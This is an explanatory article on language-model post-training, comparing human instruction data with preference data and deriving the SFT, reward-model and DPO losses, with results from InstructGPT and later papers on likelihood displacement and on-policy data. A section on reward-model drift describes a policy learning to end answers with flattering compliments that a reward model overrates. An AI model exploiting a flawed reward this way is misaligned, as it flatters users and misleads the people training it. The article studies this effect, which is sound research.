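# Human-written instruction data and preference data: how they differ in post-training

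## What are instruction data and preference data, and where does each enter training?

A large language model starts out as a program that predicts text. In a later phase called post-training, developers turn it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. This phase uses two kinds of data from people. Instruction data is a set of prompts, each paired with an answer for the model to imitate. In the original form of this data, a person writes the answer. Preference data is a set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a judgement of which answer is better. Older papers call instruction data "demonstrations" and preference data "comparisons". Annotators are the people developers pay to write or judge the answers.

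### From base model to assistant

Training begins with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush's name and then ran on through the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

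Those two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. Post-training moves probability from some answers to others, so each version saved along the way, called a checkpoint, is a slightly different policy.

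Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. Developers train the base model on instruction data, which consists only of prompts followed by good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, as in pretraining, and training raises the probability of each token in the given answers. After SFT, the model fairly reliably responds to a question with an answer.

Preference fine-tuning starts from the SFT checkpoint and uses preference data in one of two ways. In the older method, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers in agreement with the annotators' choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO (proximal policy optimization), then samples answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and reinforces those that score well. The newer method, DPO (direct preference optimization), skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly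 on the preference pairs. Both methods penalize the policy for drifting too far from a frozen reference model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint.

Instruction data comes first because a choice between two answers is useful only if the model can produce answers worth comparing, and a base model often cannot. Lambert describes a strong starting point as a requirement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common name for the reward-model route. According to him, the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some recipes add a further stage of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

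### One prompt, two records

In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert uses a simple prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Instruction data and preference data can both start from this prompt.

For instruction data, the developer sends the prompt to an annotator, who writes an answer such as "Air scatters blue sunlight more than red, so blue light reaches us from all over the sky." The record contains only the prompt and that answer, and no model is used to create it.

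To collect preference data, the developer samples two answers to the prompt from a model. In Lambert's example, answer A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says vaguely that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator writes neither answer but picks A, which makes A the chosen answer and B the rejected answer.

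| | Instruction record | Preference record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | From a user or an annotator | From a user or an annotator |
| Answer text | One answer, which an annotator writes | Two or more answers, which a model produces |
| Judgement | None, beyond the decision to include the answer | An annotator's choice or ranking |
| What is missing | Any worse alternative, and how much worse it is | How good the chosen answer is, and what a better one would look like |

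The information missing from the bottom row matters as much as what is there. If a developer has only the written sentence about scattering, the record doesn't show how the annotator would have ranked a vague answer against a confident false one, or which faults the annotator was trying to avoid, though those judgements may well have guided the writing.

The preference record does contain a worse answer, but it has no absolute standard of quality. If the vague answer B were paired with a new answer claiming that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, a sensible annotator would pick B. The same text would then be rejected in one record and chosen in another. In *Preference Data*, his book chapter on collecting such judgements, Lambert writes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternative. He adds that a model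 can learn from a comparison even when every answer in it is wrong. Choosing the slightly less bad answer still indicates a direction of improvement.

Some interfaces ask annotators not only which answer they prefer but how strongly, on a scale of five or eight points. An eight-point scale rules out ties because it has no midpoint. Anthropic used such a scale in its early work on the Claude models, but Lambert notes that developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training the reward model, as others have done. Even a strong preference measures only the gap between two answers, so a developer who wants to know how good an answer is on its own must ask for a separate rating.

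### The example of InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for this use of both kinds of data. The company was selling access to GPT-3, a base model, and customers had trouble getting it to do what they asked. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, for example, GPT-3 might well respond with more phrases like the request (Fortune, 2022). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed the problem to GPT-3's training, which taught it to predict the next word of internet text rather than do the task the user wants.

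Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the remedy. They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The same team produced both kinds of data, which went into three steps:

1. Contractors wrote answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (SFT).
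2. Contractors ranked several model answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings.
3. The researchers used PPO to train the SFT model against the reward model, on prompts that needed no human label.

| Training set | Prompts | From contractors | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
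| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, because each answer is compared with every other, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The 33,207 prompts would therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues say only that there are an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts. Pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so they carry less information than the same number of independent choices.

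The SFT figure, usually summarized as "about 13,000 written answers", on the other hand, makes the writing look like more work than it was. Early in the project, contractors often wrote one instruction with several worked cases, such as an instruction to label the sentiment of a tweet, followed by labeled tweets. The researchers then made several training examples from each instruction by varying which cases appeared in the prompt, so many of the answers were very short. Including the validation set, the median answer was 18 tokens long for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

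Contractors wrote many of the SFT prompts but few of the prompts for the later stages. Customers seldom sent instructions to plain GPT-3 because it did not follow them well, so contractors had to write the first batch. OpenAI trained an early model on those prompts and answers by SFT alone and opened it to customers in early 2021. Customers then sent it the kind of prompts the researchers wanted, and these made up most of the prompts for the later stages. Collecting preference data also relied on models trained on instruction data, since SFT checkpoints produced most of the answers that contractors ranked. A smaller share came from PPO checkpoints. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new rankings on the best current policy each time.

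A reward model that learns only from comparisons has no natural zero, because adding ten points to every score doesn't change how well it agrees with the annotators. Before starting PPO, the project's researchers therefore used the instruction data to set a zero point, shifting the scores so that the contractors' written answers averaged zero.

In the final evaluation, contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, plus or minus 3 points. They liked GPT-3 least, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt, the SFT model and then the PPO models, which they liked best. This ranking is good evidence that preference fine-tuning improved on SFT alone. It can't be used to compare the value of a written answer with that of a judgement, because the later stages also had more prompts, and most of those came from real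 customers, while most of the SFT prompts were invented.

Few developers now divide the work as OpenAI did then. Models produce much of both kinds of data. Lambert reports that synthetic answers have become the dominant source for SFT sets, and many teams use AI judgements in place of human ones. The mix of human and AI data behind the latest commercial models is not public.

### Lambert's claim about the two kinds

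Teams still use human data, and those that buy it have to plan for each kind differently. Lambert describes collecting preference data as a high-stakes period, for which a team must already have its training infrastructure, evaluation tools and plans for using the data in place. He describes buying human-written instruction data as "less of a time crunch".

His explanation relies on the view that the answers in preference data should be on-policy, by which he means that they come from the model being trained or a close relative of it, such as a recent checkpoint. He argues that instruction data does not need to be on-policy for two reasons. First, developers apply it directly to a base model, so the idea of on-policy data "doesn't really apply". Second, the SFT loss function, the quantity that training minimizes, does not require the contrast between a better and a worse answer that preference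 fine-tuning needs.

This is a practitioner's remark, a few sentences long, and Lambert does not present it as an experimental result. In the same chapter, he concedes that the need for on-policy data is "not well documented" even for preferences, though he cites research in its favour. On his account, the schedule is easier at least partly because teams are free to choose where the answers come from, and they have that freedom because of the base model and the loss. These two reasons are independent. If a team trains on written answers at a later checkpoint, the reason based on the base model no longer applies, and the conclusion depends on the loss alone.

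Each step in the argument can fail separately. The two loss functions may not differ in the way the argument needs. Answers from outside the model may harm only preference fine-tuning, or they may harm SFT too. The difference in time and cost could be real but have other causes, such as the hours people need to write or judge an answer, or how vendors schedule their annotators.

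## What does each loss function learn from its data?

Lambert's second reason for treating instruction data as easier to buy is that SFT doesn't need a contrast between a better and a worse answer, while preference fine-tuning does. This is a claim about the loss functions, and it is easy to check because both losses follow in a few lines from simple assumptions. Below, x is a prompt, y is an answer, and π(y) is the policy's probability of answering x with y. Logarithms are natural, so a fall of 1 in an answer's log-probability makes the answer about 2.7 times less likely.

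### Imitating a written answer

Since π(y) is a product of token probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and the SFT loss is that sum with its sign reversed:

SFT loss = −log π(y₁) − log π(y₂ | y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁) = −log π(y)

Each term measures how improbable the model found one token of the written answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Unlike in pretraining, developers mask the prompt, as Lambert's RLHF Book explains. They leave its tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict what users type. In a conversation with several turns, they mask everything the user wrote and train on either all the assistant's replies or only the last.

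The formula contains one answer and works without a rejected one because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so raising the written token's probability must lower the combined probability of the others. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Differentiating the loss shows that one training step raises the written token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its current probability.

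In the written answer about the sky, the annotator continued "Air scatters blue sunlight more than" with "red". Suppose the model gives "red" a probability of 0.2, "other" 0.5 and "violet" 0.1. The training step pushes "other" down five times as hard as "violet", even though "more than other colours" would have been a decent continuation and "more than violet" is false, since air scatters violet light more than blue. The strength of the push depends only on the probability the model gave each word, and nothing in the record marks one alternative as worse than another. So SFT does, in a sense, contrast the written answer with everything else the model might have produced, but no person has judged those alternatives.

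A preference pair adds a second answer and a judgement of which is better, but not the reason for that judgement. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, points out that if the chosen answer is shorter, friendlier and more accurate, the model cannot learn which difference decided the choice.

### Scoring answers from choices

A preference record contains no score to predict, only a winner. To get from winners to scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that a judge prefers one item to another with a probability equal to its share of their combined strength. If c is the chosen answer, d the rejected one, and r(y) the logarithm of an answer's strength, then

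P(c beats d) = exp r(c) / (exp r(c) + exp r(d)) = σ(r(c) − r(d))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. The second equality follows from dividing the numerator and denominator by exp r(c).

Developers fit the reward model by making the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. That is the same as minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability:

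reward-model loss = −log σ(r(c) − r(d))

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. It drops to 0.127 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.127 if it trails by 2, so most of the training signal comes from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

A reward model has no natural zero because the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant k to both leaves that difference unchanged, since (r(c) + k) − (r(d) + k) = r(c) − r(d). The constant can also be different for every prompt, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. A reward model that scores every answer about the sky near 50 and every answer about gradient descent near −3 fits the annotators' choices exactly as well as one that centres both on zero.

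Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proved that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an offset that depends on the prompt. In practice, an arbitrary offset can make reinforcement learning noisy. They interpret the practice of setting the score of human-written answers to zero, which InstructGPT's developers followed, as a rough correction for this.

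### From scores to a policy

With π₀ for the reference model, PPO's objective is to maximize the average, over answers y that the policy itself samples, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. Developers need the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without it the policy can start producing strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues also tried adding the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text to the objective, which amounts to using the next-token loss alongside the reinforcement learning. This recovered much of the performance that PPO had lost on public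 benchmarks.

The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. Define

q(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, the number that makes q add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(q(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this expression for r(y) into the PPO objective cancels the π₀ terms and leaves β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from q. Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero and the policy equals q. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the same derivation line by line.

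The best policy is therefore the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by score. A made-up case with three possible answers shows the effect of β:

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 0.1, answer C would have more than 99.9 percent of the probability. Z(x) is a short sum when there are only three answers, but for a real model it runs over every text the model could produce, so nobody can compute it. PPO moves the model toward q by sampling answers and adjusting the model, which doesn't require Z(x).

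### Training directly on the pairs

Rafailov and colleagues found another way round. The rearranged formula expresses an answer's score through the policy that would be optimal for that score. Inserted into the Bradley-Terry model, which needs only a difference of scores, it gives

r(c) − r(d) = β log(q(c) / π₀(c)) + β log Z(x) − β log(q(d) / π₀(d)) − β log Z(x)

The two Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the policy in training in the place of q, and taking the negative log-likelihood as before, gives

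DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − β log(π(d) / π₀(d)) )

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the reward-model loss but replaces the score with β log(π(y) / π₀(y)), called the implicit reward, so the policy also serves as its own reward model. Here π is the policy being trained and π₀ is the reference policy.

The cancellation works only because both answers belong to the same prompt. If the chosen answer responded to a question about the sky and the rejected one to a question about gradient descent, their unknown sums would differ and would not cancel. A single answer labeled "good" also leaves an unknown sum, because there is no second answer to cancel it. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), the best-known method for unpaired good and bad labels, compares each answer's implicit reward with an estimated baseline instead of with another answer's reward.

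Each DPO step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step has more weight when the model, compared with the reference model, favours the rejected answer more strongly. The weight starts at 0.5β and shrinks towards zero as the model increasingly favours the chosen answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that leaving the weight out can cause the model to degenerate. This may be because log-probabilities have no lower limit, so a constant weight would keep lowering the rejected answer's log-probability indefinitely.

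One experiment in the DPO paper tests what the rejected answers contribute. Each method started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model and used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Fine-tuning on only the chosen summaries, with the SFT loss, brought no significant improvement. DPO, which also used the rejected summaries, produced summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO reached 57 percent. The chosen summaries came from a similarly trained model, so GPT-J probably had little to learn by imitating them. The experiment covered one task and a model with 6 billion parameters, small by later standards, but it is very direct evidence that comparisons contain information the chosen summaries alone do not.

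### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely, which can't happen with the SFT loss on a single answer. For example, with β = 0.1, the loss on a preference pair starts at 0.693, because the policy and the reference model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −43 and the rejected answer's from −38 to −51, the log-ratios become −3 and −13. Their difference is 10, which β scales to 1, so the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313.

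| | Before | After this run | After another possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of chosen answer | −40 | −43 | −35 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer | −38 | −51 | −43 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| SFT loss on chosen answer | 40 | 43 | 35 |

The run was a success by the DPO loss, but the chosen answer became about 20 times less likely, which would have raised the SFT loss on it by 3. In the last column, the chosen answer becomes more likely and the DPO loss is the same, because the two outcomes differ only by a constant of 8 in both log-probabilities. Such a constant is harmless for a separate reward model. But DPO computes its scores from the policy's own probabilities, so subtracting 8 from both log-probabilities moves probability to some third answer that no annotator has looked at.

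Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest experiment, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time, and the models had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" also cut the probability of "Yes", from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained instead, which is harmless.

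In a second experiment, closer to practice, the researchers tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two answers per request from the model itself and had a judge model mark each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO training on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. Both models had already been fairly cautious, so in more than 70 percent of the pairs the rejected answer was also a refusal. Training lowered the probability of refusals in order to rank one above another, and some of that probability shifted to answers that complied.

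The common element is similarity between the two answers. A model represents each token as a vector, and a DPO step moves its internal state along the difference between the chosen and rejected vectors. If the vectors for "No" and "Never" are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including the meaning "no", and the tokens that align with the remainder become more likely. Razin and colleagues used this idea to score how similar two answers are in the model's internal representations, then trained on batches of 512 pairs with different scores. The more similar the answers in each pair were, the more the probability of the chosen answers fell. With the least similar pairs, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

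The batches of dissimilar pairs also show that DPO can make chosen answers more likely, contrary to an argument described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) that it inevitably makes them less likely. The argument correctly holds that, for answers drawn from the reference model, the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) is a KL divergence with a minus sign, so it can't be positive. But this average covers all such answers, so the log-ratio can rise for the chosen ones if it falls further for the others.

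Longer answers add another mechanism, because once the two texts have diverged, training pushes down the words of the rejected answer with no opposing push. Lowering one token's score there raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains most. SFT does the opposite, lowering the most likely of the other tokens most. Because the network uses the same parameters for every answer, the shift also affects the chosen one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) follows the researchers Ren and Sutherland in calling this the squeezing effect, and reports that training Pythia-410M, a small research model, on Anthropic's dialogue preferences lowered the probability of the chosen answers by 11.90 log units and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, while the probability of the model's own top answer rose by 5.85.

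*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) shows why the KL penalty in the objective DPO comes from doesn't prevent this. The DPO loss also follows from a different problem, in which the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. With two answers per prompt, some answer outside the dataset would nearly always score at least as well as those in it. When that happens, the best solution to this second problem gives every answer in the dataset at most 1/e, or 37 percent, of its reference probability. Real training may stop well short of that related problem's optimum, but the result shows that nothing in the loss itself keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling.

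### How much it matters, and the remedies

DPO is widely used and generally improves models, so displacement must often be harmless. One reason is that the model was almost never going to produce the exact wording of the chosen answer anyway. A log-probability of −40, for example, is about four chances in a billion billion. It matters more whether similar answers also become less likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of other answers with a similar meaning, so similar answers tend to rise or fall together.

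In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) examined where in a text the probability falls. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO, most tokens moved by less than 2.5 log units, but the token that fell most in an answer typically dropped by about 10. A few tokens account for much of the drop, which would explain how quality can improve while the whole text becomes less probable. Lambert writes that the practical impact is "not well known", but he suspects the drop is one reason why methods that sample fresh answers during training can beat plain DPO.

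The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by some weight, to the DPO loss. In the worked example, the run lowered the DPO loss by 0.38 and raised the SFT loss by 3, so with any weight above about 0.13 it would have increased the combined loss. Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term stopped the collapse in refusals, but that training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the least similar answers raised refusal rates more than adding the term did. That method discards 95 percent of the pairs after people have been paid to judge them, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs may still hold useful information that a different training method could extract.

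Keeping the implicit reward of chosen answers stable doesn't prevent every side effect. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), an SFT term kept that reward almost flat, between −0.072 and 0.052, while the implicit reward of rejected answers fell to −14.2. The model still got worse at tasks outside the target of the training.

Im and colleagues add a term to DPO that penalizes any change in the combined probability of the two answers being compared. In their example, a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain only the judgement that B is better than A. DPO can satisfy this by lowering A to 0.2 and B to 0.25, for instance, which leaves 0.55 for C. With the extra term, B has to gain what A loses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct they report relative gains of more than 20 percent on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, and more than 9 percent on general benchmarks.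 Pipano and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with one whose minimum lies at the reference probability, so that near that point it penalizes decreases as much as increases. Their version reduced displacement but did only about as well as DPO on standard tests, so displacement can't have been doing much damage on those tests. The refusal experiment is a better guide to the danger, which lies in narrow training on near-identical answers when the opposite of the chosen answer is readily available.

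### How often the data can be reused

Developers can train a model on the same records several times, and each full pass is called an epoch. Ouyang and colleagues ran 16 epochs of SFT on their written answers. The loss on held-out answers began to rise after the first epoch, which is usually a sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. They kept training because both the reward model's scores and human ratings of the outputs continued to improve.

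The reward model had no such tolerance, and it overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one pass meant training on the same text up to eight times. The pairs also overlap in the information they carry. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry. The researchers solved the overfitting by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The model then scores each answer once, and the 36 comparisons contribute to one update with the weight of a single example. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a good deal, and training took less computation. According to the RLHF Book, the most common practice is to train reward models for one epoch.

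Comparing sixteen passes with less than one overstates the difference. Part of the reward model's trouble came from the shuffling, and the SFT model also overfitted after one epoch, as measured by held-out loss. But that loss is a better measure of what developers need from a reward model than from an SFT model. For SFT, it measures how well the model predicts the exact wording of an unseen answer, which can get worse while the model's own answers get better. A reward model produces only a score, so it becomes less useful when its held-out predictions get worse.

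### Covering the data or concentrating on the best

The losses also lead to different spreads of answers. Suppose people answer a prompt in various ways, and D(y) is the share who would give answer y. The average SFT loss equals the KL divergence of D from the policy π, called the forward KL, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. Each term is weighted by D(y), so the loss grows without limit as the policy's probability for an answer that people do write approaches zero. This pushes the policy to cover every answer in the data. If a tenth of annotators repeat a misconception, the best policy under this loss repeats it a tenth of the time. Rafailov and colleagues use a similar case to argue for preferences: a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but it shouldn't assert it in half of its answers.

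Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, that of the policy π from the reweighted reference q. This reverse KL weights each answer by the policy's own probability of giving it. An answer that the policy never gives therefore adds nothing to the sum, however good it is, while one that it gives often adds a lot if its probability under q is low. As a result, a policy that can't match q exactly does best to concentrate on some of the high-scoring answers and drop the rest. Even a policy that matches q exactly will concentrate if β is small, as in the table, where the probability of answer C rose from 0.20 to 0.80. Annotators' mistakes still affect the policy, but through the scores.

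SFT can also concentrate probability on a single answer, since a model trained for enough epochs on one written answer per prompt may memorize it. SFT spreads probability across different answers when the data contains many similar prompts that different annotators have answered in different ways.

The loss functions also average over answers from different sources. The SFT loss averages over whatever people wrote. PPO averages over answers that the policy has just sampled, so it is on-policy by construction, although its reward model learned from older answers. DPO averages over a fixed set of pairs, and its derivation assumes nothing about who or what produced them. Lambert is right that preference fine-tuning needs a judged contrast between answers and SFT does not. But this doesn't mean both answers must come from the model being trained, because the DPO loss can be computed even if people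 wrote both answers.

Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless wanted the reference model to be close to the source of the pairs. They normally sample both answers from the reference model. For Anthropic's dialogue data, where the model that wrote the answers was unknown, they created a reference model by fine-tuning a base model on the chosen answers, so that the pairs would at least resemble what it might produce.

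## Why should preference data come from the model being trained?

The DPO and reward model losses work the same whoever wrote the answers, so any reason to use preference data from the model being trained must come from what happens during training. Researchers have proposed several reasons and tested most of them, but they don't all use "on-policy" to mean the same thing.

### Three meanings of "on-policy"

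In reinforcement learning, an update is on-policy only if it uses answers sampled from the exact weights it is about to change. After that update the weights are different, so the same answers are off-policy. Nobody can collect human judgements to this standard, because training would have to stop after every update while people read the new answers.

For preference data, Lambert also accepts answers from a recent checkpoint. He reasons that each model has its own writing patterns, so data from a closely related model is more reliable where optimization matters most.

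People also use "on-policy" to mean that labels are collected during training rather than before it. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from the question of who produced the answers. It calls training online if it keeps gathering fresh data and offline if it uses a fixed dataset. A team that samples pairs from its SFT checkpoint, has people judge them and then runs DPO is training offline on answers that were on-policy when training started. A team that keeps buying new judgements of answers from another company's model as it trains is training online on off-policy answers.

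| | Answers from the exact current weights | Answers from a recent checkpoint | Labels made during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Nearly | Yes | Reward-model scores, yes; human judgements, no |
| Repeated rounds of preference collection | No | Yes | Yes, between rounds |
| Offline DPO on pairs from the SFT checkpoint | Only at the first update | Yes | No |
| Offline DPO on a public dataset | No | Usually not | No |

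PPO is only nearly on-policy because it may use one sampled answer for several updates, and the model changes with each update. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) explains that PPO filters out answers whose probability has changed too much since it sampled them.

No person looks at PPO's fresh answers (last cell in the PPO row), and the human labels used to train its reward model may be months old. When PPO beats offline DPO, the result is therefore evidence that fresh answers help, but little evidence about whether a team should pay people for fresh judgements.

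### The reward model loses accuracy as the policy moves

A reward model is fitted to people's comparisons of a particular set of answers, but the policy's answers change as it trains against that reward model. Suppose one in 10,000 answers from the SFT checkpoint ends with a string of compliments to the user, which annotators would consider worthless. A dataset of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 answers, so there is an 82 percent chance that annotators never see one of these. The reward model would then have no examples of them to learn from, and might by chance score them 1.2 points too high.

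The best policy reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β). With β at 0.1, a reward error of 1.2 points multiplies the weight of answers that end with compliments by exp(12), or about 163,000. If all other answers score the same, the best policy ends 94 percent of its answers with compliments. Real training stops well short of that optimum but moves toward it.

A second round of collection would fix this quickly. Among 1,000 pairs sampled from the new policy, about 110 would pair an answer that contains compliments with one that doesn't, and annotators would show no preference for the compliments. 1,000 pairs from the old checkpoint would probably include no such pair. This is the best argument for collecting preference data repeatedly, and the answers only need to come from a recent checkpoint.

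Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed this drift directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a model with 11 billion parameters to predict human choices on four public datasets, then treated its choices as the truth and used them to relabel the datasets. They used the relabelled pairs to train a judge and policies with 770 million parameters each. In online training, the policy sampled two answers, the judge picked the better one, and the policy learned from that pair. The researchers compared the judge's picks with the larger model's at ten points during training. The judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the answers in the original dataset.

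As measured by the large model, the policy's answers got better and then worse as it moved further from the SFT checkpoint. The researchers attribute the decline partly to the small judge becoming less accurate. Offline training directly on the relabelled pairs showed the same rise and fall, but online training generally gave better answers at the same KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was large for summaries and for Anthropic's helpfulness data, and smaller for the other two. The researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the gap.

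Lambert's chapter on preference data cites different evidence, a benchmark for reward models that he helped to write. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one correct answer among four. Malik and colleagues also checked how well the benchmark scores predict results in practice. The scores were good predictors for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. For PPO, a high score did not guarantee good results, which could drop significantly if developers had built the reward model from a model of a different lineage than the policy.

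This supports Lambert's point only indirectly, because the finding concerns which checkpoint developers build the reward model from. A team could start from its own checkpoint and still train the reward model entirely on comparisons between other models' answers. The finding does fit the drift account, since best-of-N only chooses among answers the policy already gives, while PPO moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates.

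### Pairs the model would never produce

Suppose a model that is asked why the sky is blue answers correctly 70 percent of the time, and answers that the sky reflects the sea the other 30 percent. If an annotator compares these two answers, the preference pair targets a mistake the model really makes. A pair from another model might instead favor a plain answer over one written as a legal contract. The model being trained never answers the question in that style, so this pair doesn't correct any mistake it makes.

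The DPO loss doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose training lowers the contract's probability from one in a billion to one in a trillion, while the plain answer's probability doesn't change. With β at 0.1, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.41. That drop suggests the model has learned a lot, but the change has freed less than a billionth of the probability for better answers, and the sea still appears 30 percent of the time.

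Tang and colleagues tested how much the source of the pairs matters for offline training. They compared the original datasets with three new sets of pairs, all labelled by the large model:

| Source of the two answers | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset, on which the SFT model had trained | Hard to beat |
| SFT model, and a policy after 800 steps of online training | About as good, depending on the dataset |
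| Policies after 800 and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Policy after 4,000 steps, for both answers | Barely better than the SFT model |

The last row has the best answers of the four, since the policy after 4,000 steps was far better than the SFT model, but those pairs didn't help. They should have helped most if DPO simply taught the model to imitate the preferred answer and avoid the rejected one. The pairs in the third row didn't help either, though the answers in each pair should differ clearly in quality. In both sets that did help, at least one answer in each pair resembled what the SFT model itself would have written.

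This result also affects the interpretation of the comparison between online and offline training. The researchers had fine-tuned the SFT model on both the chosen and the rejected answers in their datasets, so the offline pairs were already close to on-policy at the start. The gap they measured therefore mostly reflects the difference between data that matches the policy only at the start and data that matches it throughout training. Offline pairs from an unrelated model might have led to even worse results.

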